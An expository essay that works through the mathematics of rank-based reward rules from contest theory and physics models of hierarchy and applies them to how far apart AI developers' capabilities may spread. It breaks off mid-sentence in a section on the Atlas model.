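# Rank-based selection rules and the spread of capability among AI developers

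## What it means to reward a rank, and how a field's spread is measured

AI companies compete for rewards that often depend on rank, such as the top spot in a public ranking, customers who want the best model, and a reputation for being ahead. A rank-based rule rewards players according to their place in an ordering, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. Economists have studied these rules since the early 1980s as a way of paying workers, and physicists have simulated them as a way that hierarchies form. Both lines of work bear on whether the choice of rewarding the first, a middle or the last place affects how far apart AI developers end up and how much they spend on safety.

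### Ranks and thresholds

Brandt, Fischer and Shoham (2006), in *On Strictly Competitive Multi-Player Games*, define a ranking game as one in which each player's payoff depends only on that player's position in a ranking. Their players want to do well relative to their opponents, so moving up the ranking never reduces a player's payoff. Here, rank-based rules also include those that do not favour the top. A first-wins rule rewards the highest-ranked player in each contest, a middle-wins rule rewards an intermediate player, and a last-wins rule rewards the lowest-ranked. Ben-Naim, Kahng and Kim, in *Dynamics of Multi-Player Games*, illustrate the middle-wins rule with politics, where being a centrist is often an advantage, and the last-wins rule with welfare systems in which the rich support the poor.

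Suppose three developers score 50, 57 and 58 on a capability test. A first-wins rule pays the developer with 58, and it would pay that developer the same amount if the scores were 50, 51 and 90. In the first set of scores, the top two developers are 1 point apart and the bottom two are 7 points apart, but each pair is one place apart in rank. McGee and Ocampo (2025), in *Beyond Ranks*, make the same complaint about studies of income mobility: in a very unequal society, climbing a few places changes incomes little among the poor and a lot near the top.

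An absolute standard rewards every developer that meets it. A pass mark of 55 rewards two of the three developers, a mark of 60 rewards none and a mark of 45 rewards all three. The result for the developer with 57 doesn't depend on the others' scores, so one developer's success doesn't reduce the others' chances. Under a rank-based rule, by contrast, a developer can move up only if another moves down.

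Rank discards a lot of information, but a principal might still reward it, mainly because levels are hard to measure. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, found that in their simplest model, where workers are identical and indifferent to risk, a well-chosen standard draws out the same effort as a rival does. Rank has the advantage if it costs less to observe who did better than to measure how well each did. A second reason to reward rank is that bad luck can hit everyone. If the test turns out 10 points harder than planned, the three developers score 40, 47 and 48 and all miss the mark of 55, but their order stays the same. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* shows that, for a principal who sees only output, the best rank-based scheme beats the best set of separate contracts when the shared shock varies widely enough, and that the separate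 contracts win when there is no shared shock.

Many real contests reward rank but also require entrants to meet a fixed standard. One example in *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) is the Netflix Prize, which was for the best algorithm for predicting film ratings, provided it was at least 10% more accurate than Netflix's own. In the US military's 2004 race for driverless cars, the top-ranked vehicle fell far short of the standard, covering only 7.32 miles of a 142-mile course. Drugov and colleagues note that if a contest instead gives an equal prize to everyone who meets the standard, the players are effectively not competing with each other.

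AI law relies on thresholds that are less absolute than they look. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations and places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These are pass marks, but the EU Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models (*AI Act Documents*), and it requires the Commission to amend the threshold when the state of the art calls for it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions so that they keep applying to the frontier.

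A threshold that follows the frontier works partly like a rank-based rule. If the leader in the example jumps from 58 to 80 and the threshold rises too, the developer still at 57 can drop out of the law's scope. Its status depends on its rivals, as it would under a rank-based rule, but also on how far it is from them, which doesn't affect rank.

### Four things a reward can be

"Reward" can mean a gain in capability, a prize that motivates developers, being copied, or being allowed to stay in the field. These have different and sometimes opposite effects on how far apart the developers are in capability.

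In the model of Ben-Naim and colleagues, a win is itself a gain in strength, because the model measures a player's strength by their number of wins. Lazear and Rosen treat the reward as a prize. They observe that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although nobody's skills triple in a day. The higher salary makes sense as a prize that motivates everyone who hopes for the job in the years before the promotion. When the reward is being copied, the winner gains nothing directly, but the others come to resemble the winner. If the reward is survival, the field can become narrower without any player having improved.

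For the three invented scores, the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) starts at 3.6 points.

| What a good rank brings | What happens | Scores afterwards | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain in capability | The leader gains 1 point | 50, 57, 59 | 3.9 |
| A prize that motivates | Nothing at the award itself; any effect came earlier, through effort and risk | 50, 57, 58 | 3.6 |
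| Being copied | The other two close half their distance to the leader | 54, 57.5, 58 | 1.8 |
| Staying in the field | The lowest-ranked developer leaves | 57, 58 | 0.5 |

A single first-place ranking may bring a developer customers and revenue to spend on computing power, but it may also spur rivals to work harder and show them what to imitate. So we can tell very little about the spread of capability just from knowing that a contest rewards first place.

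### Width, growth and order

Spread here means how far apart players are in capability. Common measures are the standard deviation, the gap between two ranks, and the lag in months. These measures can show different trends. For example, if a leader improves by 2 points a month and a follower repeats each step four months later, the follower is 8 points behind. If the leader speeds up to 4 points a month and the follower still repeats each step after four months, the gap grows to 16 points but the lag stays the same. Whether the field appears to be spreading out therefore depends on whether one plots scores or dates.

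Any gap in points also depends on the scale. When everyone nears full marks on a test, the gaps between the top players shrink, whereas the ranking stays the same under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. That is roughly why Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares tests by how similarly they rank models rather than by their scores.

Ben-Naim and colleagues write of "clear differentiation" between strong and weak players. The word "differentiated" suits a field with a spread, but it doesn't separate three questions: how wide the gaps are, whether they keep growing, and whether the order is stable. For example, a field can have wide gaps that stopped growing long ago, or narrow gaps and a new leader every month.

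Economists who study whether poor countries catch up with rich ones have had to distinguish changes in spread from changes in rank. In *Simple Measures of Convergence in Per Capita GDP*, Boyle and McCarthy repeat an example from football. In a league with a fixed number of teams, the spread of places is necessarily the same every season, but the order of the teams can change completely. In their income data, the spread among high-income countries, measured relative to the average, had fallen by 1980 to 53% of its 1960 level, with no statistically significant change in the order. Among low-income countries, it had risen by 1992 to 132% of its 1960 level, and the order had changed significantly.

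O'Neill and Van Kerm (2008), in *An Integrated Framework for Analysing Income Convergence*, express the change in inequality as ΔG = R − BC. G is the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone is equal. BC is the fall in inequality that faster growth among the laggards would bring if nobody changed rank, and R is the amount of inequality that overtaking adds back. Suppose two developers score 50 and 58, then swap scores. The Gini coefficient is 0.037 before and after, so ΔG is zero, but BC and R are both 0.074 because the laggard grew faster, passed the leader and opened an equal gap. If both developers had stood still, ΔG, BC and R would all be zero, so the spread alone cannot distinguish a swap from no change.

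Stability of order needs its own measures. *Dynamics of ranking* (2021), which compares 30 ranking lists from nature and society, uses two. Rank turnover is the number of players that have ever appeared on a list, divided by the list's length. Rank flux is the probability that a player enters or leaves the list at a given moment. Most of the 30 lists were stable at the top, but only the most closed ones were also stable at the bottom. It therefore makes sense to measure stability separately for the leaders and the rest.

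### Better, or good at something else

All of this assumes that players differ on a single scale from worse to better (vertical spread). But developers may also specialise. If one leads in programming and another in mathematics, we can learn little about either from the gap between their averages.

The single line is a fair approximation for current AI models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sums of test scores that explain most of the variation among models. The sum that explained the most, in which every test counted positively, accounted for about half of the variation. A second, only borderline significant, picked out models that were good at acting as agents but bad at vision and mathematics, mostly Anthropic's Claude models. The rest looked like noise. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*,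 tested 26 newer models on 17 benchmarks and found specialisation too weak to exploit when choosing a model for a given question. Regulators may also come to rely on this approximation. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a capability measure with very few dimensions for deciding which models count as high-impact.

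Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the dominant dimension. One underlying ability may govern performance everywhere, or customers may want many abilities and developers may pay to improve each of them. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second. If the second explanation is right, the single ordering will last only as long as developers keep paying to improve all of those abilities at once.

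### Where ranks count in AI

The most visible case is the leaderboard, a published ranking of models by test scores or users' votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major laboratory uses Arena, which ranks models by blind votes, and that Arena's paid evaluation service has annualized revenue of $100 million.

Arena models with very similar scores can also be several ranks apart. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the board for the week of 16 to 22 November, lists the top four models at 1527, 1520, 1513 and 1511 points, and the models ranked 7th to 10th are within 2 points of one another. The first three models are all Google's, so the nearest rival developer, Meta, is fourth among models but second among companies. Eleven weeks earlier, in the edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the start of September, an Anthropic model led with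 1507 points, 2 points ahead of another Anthropic model and within the margin of error. Between the two editions, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, fell ten places, from 12th to 22nd, while its score fell by one point, from 1489 to 1488.

Customers apply a rank-based rule when they buy whichever model ranks first, but not all customers do this. The automated routers that Wang and colleagues studied are meant to send each question to the cheapest model that can answer it, a rule that combines a pass mark with price. Investors reward a rank when they want a stake only in the likely leader. A developer also does so when it trains several variants of a model and keeps the one with the best score, though in this case the reward is survival and goes to a model rather than a company.

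### Three views

One view is that the selection rule alone determines the spread, so knowing which rank gains is enough to predict the long-run shape of the field. This view comes from physics models such as that of Ben-Naim and colleagues, in which the player at a fixed rank always wins. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) describes the people in such models as adaptive rather than rational.

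Economists who study contests hold that the effect of a rank-based rule depends on contestants' effort and risk-taking, since the same rule may lead one contestant to work harder, another to gamble and a third to give up. In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers choose how much to invest in their skills before the contest, while in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021), players choose how long to keep gambling.

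On the remaining view, copying and catching up affect the spread more than any selection rule does, because followers learn from what the leader has already done, usually for less than the leader paid. This limits the gap between them whichever ranks are rewarded.

These views disagree on three factual questions. The first is whether a high rank by itself makes a developer's capability grow faster. The physicists' account depends on this, but the economists' doesn't, because the hope of winning a prize may be enough to motivate developers. The second is whether developers change how hard they work, or how much risk they take, when they see their rank slipping. The third is how long a leader's method takes to reach everyone else. If it takes a few weeks, even a strong advantage for the winner has little time to build up.

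The models also differ in what we can learn from them about safety. Players in the physicists' models make no choices, so those models can't show when a developer would cut back on safety. If effort decides the outcome, time spent on safety leaves less time for competing. A leader that expects others to copy it within weeks may see less to gain from rushing, or may rush more to make use of its short lead.

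## The model in which the player at a fixed rank always wins

The view that the selection rule alone determines the spread is easiest to defend in the 2006 model by Ben-Naim and colleagues, where nothing else could determine it. All players start identical and none of them makes decisions. Versions of the model differ only in how many players meet in each contest and which rank wins. Still, the field looks very different depending on whether the first, middle or last player wins, and a little algebra shows why.

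### The rules

The model has N players, who all start with zero wins. In each contest, n players chosen at random meet, and the one ranked mth by past wins gets one more win. A coin toss settles ties. When n = 3, m = 1 is the first-wins rule, m = 2 the middle-wins rule and m = 3 the last-wins rule.

Suppose players with 12, 9 and 4 wins meet. Afterward they have 13, 9 and 4 wins under first-wins; 12, 10 and 4 under middle-wins; and 12, 9 and 5 under last-wins.

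One unit of time consists of N contests, in which each player competes n times and wins once on average. After t units, the average number of wins is therefore t. A player's winning rate, x, is its number of wins, k, divided by t, so the average rate is 1. Ben-Naim and colleagues calculate how winning rates vary across players when N and t are both very large.

Since wins count as strength here, a player's current rank affects how fast its strength grows. All players start with zero wins, so there is no ranking at first. Mungan and Rador (2007), in *Dynamics of Three Agent Games*, describe how coin tosses among tied players create small random differences. The first-wins rule then widens these differences, while the last-wins rule removes them.

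### When first place wins

Let F(k) be the fraction of players with fewer than k wins. This fraction falls only when a player with exactly k − 1 wins gains another one. With three players per contest and the first-wins rule, that happens when the highest of the three has exactly k − 1 wins. All three have fewer than k wins with probability F(k)³, and all three have fewer than k − 1 wins with probability F(k−1)³. The difference is the probability that the highest has exactly k − 1, which gives the rate equation

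dF(k)/dt = −[F(k)³ − F(k−1)³].

Ben-Naim and colleagues derive the same equation by adding separate terms for contests with a clear leader, two players tied for first, or all three tied.

After a long time, the players' totals cover thousands of different values, and F changes very little from one value of k to the next. We can then treat k as continuous and replace the difference between the cubes by a slope:

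∂F/∂t + 3F² ∂F/∂k = 0.

This equation omits ties because two players with thousands of wins rarely have exactly the same number. Each level of F moves along the k axis at a constant speed of 3F², so a player who is ahead of a fraction F of the field gains 3F² wins per unit of time. A direct count gives the same rate, because such a player enters three contests per unit of time and wins a contest only if both opponents rank lower, which has probability F × F.

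Since every level of F starts at zero wins and moves at a constant speed, k grows in proportion to t. The distribution then depends on k and t only through their ratio, x = k/t, which physicists call a scaling form. Setting x = 3F² and solving for F gives the long-run distribution of winning rates:

F = (x/3)^(1/2) for x up to 3, and F = 1 for higher x.

The exponent appears as 1/3 in one line of the paper but as 1/2 in the final formula. Only 1/2 gives an average winning rate of 1, while 1/3 would give 0.75. *Merger dynamics in three-agent games* (Rador and Derici, 2011) also gives a square root.

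The leader wins every contest it enters, so its rate is 3. The median player has a rate of 0.75, and a player ahead of only a tenth of the field has a rate of 0.03. The top tenth of players win 27% of contests, and the bottom half win 12.5%.

These figures assume a very large field, but there are few leading AI developers. The same count works for small fields. With ten players meeting three at a time, the long-run winning rates from first to last are 3, 2.33, 1.75, 1.25, 0.83, 0.5, 0.25, 0.08, 0 and 0. The bottom two never win again once the order has settled, because neither has two players below it.

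### When the middle place wins

Under the middle-wins rule, a player ahead of a fraction F of the field wins if one opponent ranks higher and the other lower. This can happen in two ways, so its probability is 2F(1 − F), and with three contests per unit of time the winning rate would be

x = 6F(1 − F).

This rate rises from 0 at the bottom of the field to 1.5 at the median, then falls back to 0 at the top. It can't hold for everyone in the long run, because players at the top would have the most wins while winning the least often, and those behind would catch up.

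The result is a bunch, like cars on a road when those behind are faster than those in front. Mungan and Rador, who rederive the results using the theory of shock waves, explain why the bunch holds together. A member that gains a few extra wins now tends to rank highest in its contests, so it stops winning until the others have caught up. A member that slips towards the back recovers because it ranks in the middle more often, with the weakest players still below it.

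We can find the size of the bunch from two conditions. Its members share the wins that their positions bring in, so the winning rate of the bunch is the average of 6F(1 − F) over those positions. The player just below the bunch must also win at that same rate. A faster player would have joined the bunch already, and a slower one would leave a gap between itself and the bunch, although the formula for x has no gaps in it. If F₀ is the fraction of players below the bunch, the two conditions together give

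1 = 6F₀ − 9F₀² + 4F₀³.

The solutions are F₀ = 1, which would mean there is no bunch, and F₀ = 1/4. So a quarter of the players end up in a lower tier, and three quarters are in an upper tier where everyone wins at a rate of 6 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 9/8. The formula for x still applies in the lower tier, where rates run from 0 to 9/8 and average 0.625. Rador and Derici put the top rate at 3/8, which is equivalent because the average rate in their units is 1/3 instead of 1.

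Despite the rule's name, the players in the middle of the whole field are only level with the leaders, in the same upper tier. The losers are the players who fell behind early and now rarely meet anyone weaker than themselves.

### When last place wins

Under the last-wins rule, a player needs both opponents to rank higher, so its winning rate would be 3(1 − F)², which falls from 3 for the last player to 0 for the first. Players behind are faster than players in front throughout the field, so the whole field forms one bunch. Since the average rate is 1, everyone wins at a rate of 1.

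### How the gaps grow

Parity in a sports league is usually measured by the standard deviation of the teams' win percentages, as Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues note in *Randomness in Competitions* (2012). With three players per contest, the standard deviation of winning rates is about 0.89 under first-wins, 0.27 under middle-wins and 0 under last-wins. Under first-wins, for example, the average of x² is the integral of 9F⁴ from 0 to 1, or 1.8. Subtracting the square of the average rate, which is 1, leaves a variance of 0.8, whose square root is 0.89. In American baseball, the historical standard deviation is 0.084 around an average win percentage of 0.5, or 0.17 on a scale where the average is 1. That is lower than under first-wins or middle-wins, though baseball games have only two sides and many upsets.

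A winning rate is the number of wins divided by time, t, so the standard deviation of total wins is t times the standard deviation of winning rates. When the average player has 1,000 wins, the standard deviation is about 890 wins under first-wins and 270 under middle-wins. When the average player has 10,000 wins, both figures are ten times as large. The gaps between players grow in proportion to time but stay the same relative to the average.

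The gap this model predicts between AI developers' capability scores depends on how the scores relate to accumulated wins. If the score rises in proportion to wins, the gap between the leader and the median developer grows every year under a first-wins rule. If the score rises with the logarithm of wins, the gap between a leader with 3t wins and a median developer with 0.75t wins is always log 4. Because the model determines the ratio of the players' strengths, a constant gap in scores isn't by itself evidence against it.

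Under last-wins, a standard deviation of zero means only that the gaps grow more slowly than t, not that all players have the same number of wins. The same is true of a lottery in which a random player wins each contest, where the gaps grow with the square root of t and every player's winning rate still approaches 1. We need total wins to distinguish last-wins from a lottery.

Ben-Naim and colleagues expect the totals under last-wins to form a travelling wave, a distribution that moves forward at constant speed without widening. They base this on the two-player case, where Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner found such a wave when the weaker player always advances (*On The Structure of Competitive Societies*). Differences between players stayed small, and players far above the average were extremely rare because a player who gets ahead stops winning.

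Computer scientists have proved a stronger result for a problem in which each ball goes into the least full of d bins picked at random. If the bins are players and the balls are wins, this is the last-wins rule with d players per contest. Talwar and Wieder (2013), in *Balanced Allocations*, give a short proof of a theorem by Petra Berenbrink and colleagues that the fullest bin leads the average by at most about log log N / log d plus a constant, where N is the number of bins, however many balls are thrown. For a million players meeting three at a time, the first term is about 2.4 wins. The same proof uses a bound of order log N on how far the emptiest bins fall behind. So the gaps under last-wins stay at a few wins, even when the average player has billions.

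### More players per contest

The counting argument works for any n and m. A player ahead of a fraction F of the field enters n contests per unit of time, and comes mth if m − 1 of its opponents rank higher and n − m rank lower. Its winning rate is therefore

x = C × F^(n−m) × (1 − F)^(m−1), where C = n! / [(n − m)! (m − 1)!].

For first-wins this becomes x = nF^(n−1). With two players per contest, winning rates are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Ben-Naim and Redner found the same straight-line result in *Dynamics of Social Diversity* for their two-player model when strength does not decay. The present model developed from theirs, and Castellano and colleagues trace the work that led from it to games with more players. As contests get bigger, winning rates under first-wins become more unequal. The leader's rate is n, and the standard deviation is (n − 1)/√(2n − 1), which is 0.58 for two players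 per contest, 0.89 for three and 2.06 for ten.

If the winning rank is between first and last, the formula gives a rate of zero at both ends of the field and a single peak in between. The top of the field therefore always bunches. The two conditions used for three players also give the size of the bunch in larger contests. The solutions for ten players per contest are as follows.

| Rank that wins | Share of players in the upper tier | Their winning rate | Standard deviation of winning rates |
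|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | No tied tier; the leader's rate is 10 | | 2.06 |
| 2nd | 19% | 3.1 | 1.27 |
| 5th | 63% | 1.40 | 0.57 |
| 9th | 99% | 1.006 | 0.06 |
| 10th | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Ben-Naim and colleagues point out that the outcome is of the same kind whether the second player wins or the second-to-last, even though second-wins favours strong players, as first-wins does. Under second-wins, a player who gets clear of the rest can't win again until someone catches up, so a lone leader can't last. Under second-to-last-wins, a small lower tier remains, because a player with nobody below it never comes ninth out of ten.

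The two cases differ greatly in degree, though. When second place wins, 81% of players are in the lower tier and share 40% of the wins, but when ninth place wins, only about one player in 81 is in the lower tier. A principal who cared only about the overall spread would hardly notice the difference between rewarding ninth and tenth place, but that difference determines whether the few players at the bottom advance at all.

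To check the calculations, Ben-Naim and colleagues simulated a million players meeting four or ten at a time, until the average player had 100,000 wins. The sizes of the tiers and the top winning rates agreed with the theory. They conclude from results like these that a policy meant to eliminate hierarchies has to support the very poorest. In the abstract of the journal version, they add that controlling the rank of the winner is a way to control social inequalities. No one has stated the first view more directly, and it is correct within the model.

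### When everyone enters every contest

The result becomes simpler as contests grow. Let α = m/n be the winning rank as a share of the contest's size, so that α = 1/2 means the median player wins. In the limit of very large contests, a share α of all players win at a rate of 1/α, and the rest have rates near zero. If the median player wins, half the field wins at a rate of 2 and the other half hardly ever wins. This happens because luck in the draw averages out. A weak player in a small contest sometimes meets two even weaker ones and takes the winning rank, but in a contest of thousands, every player's rank is close to its rank in the whole field.

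Convergence to this limit is slow. With ten players per contest and fifth place winning, the upper tier has 63% of the players at a rate of 1.40, compared with 50% at a rate of 2 in the limit. Ben-Naim and colleagues cite a calculation by Paul Krapivsky that the error in the size of the tier shrinks roughly as √(ln n / n). Going from 10 to 1,000 players per contest therefore reduces the error by a factor of less than six.

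But the limit holds exactly, even in a small field, if all N players enter every contest. Suppose there are ten players and third place always wins. The first three contests give one win each to three players picked by lot. From then on, the third-ranked player is always one of those three, either the one with the fewest wins or one tied for the fewest. The three therefore share all later wins and are never more than one win apart, while the other seven never win. If last place always wins, the ten players take turns. If first place always wins, the winner of the first contest wins all the others.

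With three players per contest, the first-wins rule produces a graded hierarchy only because weak players sometimes meet each other by chance. A leaderboard ranks all the leading AI models at once, so there are no such meetings, and under first-wins one developer would gain everything and the others nothing. Separate markets would bring back something like the random draw, for instance if some customers could buy only from certain developers. So even if the rule alone determined the spread of capability, we would still need to know who competes with whom to predict it.

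### Whether the order settles

In simulations with 20 players under first-wins, Ben-Naim and colleagues found that the ranking stopped changing after an initial period. If two players win at rates of 1 and 0.75 per unit of time, they are 25 wins apart on average after 100 units, and chance typically moves the gap by about 13 wins in either direction. The weaker player still has a small chance of being ahead. After 10,000 units the average gap is 2,500 wins, and chance typically moves it by only about 130. The average gap grows in proportion to time, but the effect of chance grows only with the square root of time, so overtaking becomes less and less likely.

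The frozen order reflects no difference in ability, because all players began equal and each had the same 1 in N chance of ending up first. An observer who saw only the later standings would find a leader that had long won every contest it entered, and might well credit its talent. A stable ranking of AI developers would therefore not show that the leader is better at research, since under a first-wins rule the ranking could result from early luck.

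Under last-wins, the order never settles. Players are only a few wins apart, and whoever falls behind gets the next win, so the leader and the last-placed player can swap places after a handful of contests. Middle-wins combines the two patterns. Players in the lower tier win at different rates and keep their order, while those in the upper tier win at the same rate. Ben-Naim and colleagues leave the fluctuations within the upper tier for later work, but Mungan and Rador describe a mechanism in which a member who gets ahead has to wait for the others, which implies that the order changes often there too.

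If developers grow because they rank high, and first place gets the reward, changes of leader should become rare. This prediction is among the model's easiest to compare with the AI industry, since it needs no scale for capability. If the leader keeps changing, the field either lacks this feedback or has something else strong enough to offset it.

### A warning about the word "competitive"

Ben-Naim and colleagues call the standings "most competitive" when the best player wins and "least competitive" when the worst player wins. By competitive they mean that the standings clearly separate the strong from the weak, so their most competitive field is also the most unequal. In that field, no other player can catch the leader.

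*What is the most competitive sport?*, by Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner, has the same lead author as the 2006 paper but uses "competitive" in nearly the opposite sense. It measures competitiveness by how often the team with the worse record wins. English soccer and American baseball were the most competitive, with upsets in about 45% and 44% of games, and basketball and American football were the least, with about 36% each. A competitive league in this sense is one where the teams are close. People who call the AI industry highly competitive usually mean this too, so it would be a mistake to take the 2006 paper as evidence that rewarding first place keeps developers close together.

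### What the model leaves out

The players in the model make no choices, so none of them can lose on purpose when last place wins. Ben-Naim and colleagues can therefore treat rewarding the weakest player as a pure transfer, with no effect on effort or risk-taking.

A win also always adds exactly one unit of strength, and strength never fades. Other models add upsets and decline. The assumption that wins are equal in size matters little for last-wins. Talwar and Wieder discuss balls of random weight and report that the lead over the average still doesn't depend on the number of balls, provided that very heavy balls are rare enough. An AI breakthrough that put one developer years ahead would correspond to a very heavy ball.

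The players also cannot join forces in this model. Rador and Derici let two of the three players in a contest form a temporary alliance whenever this raises the chances of both, and the two weaker players often combine against the strongest. The players' winning rates then cluster around a few distinct values instead of forming the smooth range that first-wins gives, so the field splits into layers even though the contests still favour strength.

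The model also leaves out copying, so a leader keeps its whole advantage. Copying can affect the order of the players as well as the gaps between them, sometimes by making the order more stable. In the simulations in *Don't follow the leader* (2019), the ranking essentially froze when agents mostly imitated those ranked above them, but kept changing when they mostly chose at random.

Finally, the model has the same N players compete forever. Some models of hierarchy allow turnover. In *Talent and experience shape competitive social hierarchies* (2018), for instance, a random member leaves at each step and a newcomer starts at the bottom. If a newcomer joined the model of Ben-Naim and colleagues, its chance of catching up would depend on the rule. Suppose it arrives with zero wins when the average player has 1,000, and three players meet per contest. Under first-wins or middle-wins in a large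 field, it almost never meets anyone weak enough for it to win, so it stays at the bottom. Under last-wins, it plays three contests per unit of time and wins nearly all of them, while the other players average about one win, so it catches up after about 500 units.

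## Other models in which growth depends on rank

The first-wins, middle-wins and last-wins rules differ in how a player's speed, the rate at which it gains strength, depends on the fraction of players below it. Any other process that gave players the same speeds at the same ranks would spread them out in the same way, even without contests. The first view therefore applies more widely than the 2006 model it came from. Mathematicians and physicists have also studied models in which players decline, weaker players sometimes win, gains vary in size and luck changes every player's strength. Most of the view still applies with these changes, but some of the results hold only with far more players than the AI industry has.

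### One curve for all the rules

Let v(F) be the speed of a player who is ahead of a fraction F of a very large field. If luck averages out, then

∂F/∂t + v(F) ∂F/∂k = 0,

which is the first-wins equation with v(F) in place of 3F². If speed rises all the way to the top, as under first-wins, the field fans out. If it falls towards the top, as under last-wins, the field bunches into a travelling wave. If it peaks in the middle, as under middle-wins, a tied upper tier forms and the slow players at the bottom drop behind.

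Only differences in speed change the gaps between developers. If published research gave every developer the same extra 5 units per unit of time, the whole field would advance faster but the gaps would stay the same.

Jourdain and Reygner (2012), in *Propagation of chaos for rank-based interacting diffusions and long time behaviour*, add random motion to this equation. They find that the spread can be steady only if the lowest-ranked players are faster on average than the whole field, wherever one draws the line between them and the rest. A further condition keeps the average distance between players finite. Last-wins meets the first requirement and first-wins fails it wherever the line is drawn. Middle-wins fails it when the line is anywhere in the lower half of the field, which is why its lower tier gets left behind.

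### Decline and upsets

Players never lose strength in the 2006 model, but in the earlier two-player model of Ben-Naim and Redner, all players lose strength through inactivity at a rate r until it reaches zero. The stronger player wins each contest, and each player enters one contest per unit of time, so a player stronger than a fraction F of the field gains strength at a net rate of F − r.

With r = 0.5, the lower half of the players lose strength faster than they gain it and sink towards zero, while the upper half keep rising, at speeds from 0 to 0.5. In general, a fraction r of the players form a static lower class and the rest form a rising middle class. Once r reaches 1, even the leader can't gain strength faster than it declines, and all the players stay near zero in a single class. Players in the lower class still have some strength. In Ben-Naim and Redner's calculation for r = 0.5,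 the lower class reached strengths of up to about 60 after 4,000 units of time, while the middle class reached about 2,000.

Whether decline makes this field more equal depends on the measure. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 cuts the standard deviation of speeds from 0.29 to 0.16, but it cuts the average speed proportionally more, so the ratio of standard deviation to average rises from 0.58 to 1.29.

Ben-Naim and colleagues, in *On The Structure of Competitive Societies*, also let the weaker player sometimes win. The stronger player wins with probability p and the weaker with probability 1 − p, so speed becomes

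v(F) = 1 − p − r + (2p − 1)F.

The sign of 2p − 1 determines whether speed rises or falls with rank. Together with decline, this gives four kinds of field.

| Condition | Example | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| p above 1/2, p + r below 1 | p = 5/8, r = 1/4 | Everyone rises, at speeds from 1/8 to 3/8 |
| p above 1/2, p + r above 1, r below p | p = 3/4, r = 1/2 | Half the players stay near zero and the rest rise at speeds up to 1/4 |
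| p below 1/2, r below 1/2 | p = 1/4, r = 1/4 | Everyone rises together at a speed of 1/4 |
| r above both p and 1/2 | p = 1/4, r = 3/4 | Everyone stays near zero |

One line of the paper gives r > p as a condition for the second kind of field, but the paper's formulas and example require r < p.

The third kind, the egalitarian one, is a travelling wave. In the example, the share of players falls by about 61% with each extra unit of strength ahead of the average, but by only 41% with each extra unit behind it, so players far behind the average are more common than players far ahead.

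At p = 1/2 rank makes no difference and the field spreads only through luck. Even a tiny departure from 1/2 determines whether the gaps keep growing in the long run, but its effect can take a very long time to show. If the stronger player wins 51% of contests and there is no decline, speeds range from 0.49 to 0.51. After 1,000 contests per player, this difference alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 wins, while luck alone would produce about 22. The two effects become equal only after about 15,000 contests per player. A weak feedback from rank to growth could therefore exist among AI developers without showing up in a few years of results.

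Ben-Naim and colleagues suggest applying their model to the wealth of nations. They cite United Nations figures from 1992 in which 60% of the world's population produced 5.6% of its output, and they link this large underclass to a high rate of decline. But a lower class of 60% could come from p = 1 and r = 0.6 or from p = 0.75 and r = 0.55, so we can't infer the rate of decline from its size. Castellano and colleagues complain that physicists have justified many models of social behaviour with "vague plausibility arguments" and seldom tested them against data. They also defend the models, arguing that large-scale patterns often don't depend on the details of individual behaviour. The speed curve is a good example, but this also means we can't tell from a field's shape alone which process produced it.

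### Gains of uneven size

Travelling waves also form when players gain strength in jumps of random size. *Large-scale behavior of a particle system with mean-field interaction* (Stolyar, 2021) studies a model of many computers that jointly simulate one large system. Each computer simulates one part and often can't move its clock forward while other parts lag. In the simplest version, a player gets chances to jump at random times and takes one only if K other players, picked at random, are all ahead of it. With K = 2, this is last-wins with three players per contest, except that the gains vary in size.

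Stolyar proved that a travelling wave exists whenever the chance of jumping falls continuously from 1 at the bottom of the field to 0 at the top, provided that the variance of the jump sizes is finite. The wave's exact shape is known for exponentially distributed jumps, where small jumps are common and large ones rare. If the average jump is 1, the share of players beyond a position x is

[1 + e^(Kx)]^(−1/K).

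For K = 2, the top tenth of players are at least 1.75 average jumps above the median and the bottom tenth are at least 1.27 below it, so the wave stretches further ahead than behind. When every gain is exactly one unit, by contrast, players far ahead of the average are extremely rare. So even under last-wins, one big breakthrough can put a developer well ahead for a time, but it then has to wait for the others to catch up.

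In *Modeling Flocks and Prices*, Balázs, Rácz and Tóth (2011) study a model in which a player's speed depends on its distance from the average instead of its rank. They suggest that it could describe goats in a herd or the prices of competing sellers. For exponentially distributed jump lengths, they found a travelling wave whenever players further ahead jump less often, however slight the difference. In one of their examples, a player one average jump behind the mean jumps 2.7 times as often as a player at the mean, and the standard deviation of the players' positions is 1.28 average jumps. Help keeps increasing with distance in this example, whereas under a rank-based rule the last player gets the same help whether it is 2 units behind or 200.

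### The Atlas model

In the Atlas model, which Robert Fernholz introduced to study stock markets, every player moves up and down at random, and only the lowest-ranked player gets a steady upward push. Sarantsev and Tsai (2016), in *Stationary gap distributions for infinite systems of competing Brownian particles*, explain that the model gets its name because the bottom player carries all the others, like Atlas in Greek myth. The model is a last-wins rule with luck added, and it has an exact solution for any number of players.

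Let N be the number of players and δ the speed that the push gives the last player. Take as the unit of distance the standard deviation of the movement that luck alone causes in one unit of time. Pal and Pitman (2007), in *One-dimensional Brownian particle systems with rank dependent drifts*, proved that the gaps settle into a steady pattern in which they vary independently of one another. Counting from the bottom, the jth gap has an exponential distribution with an average width of

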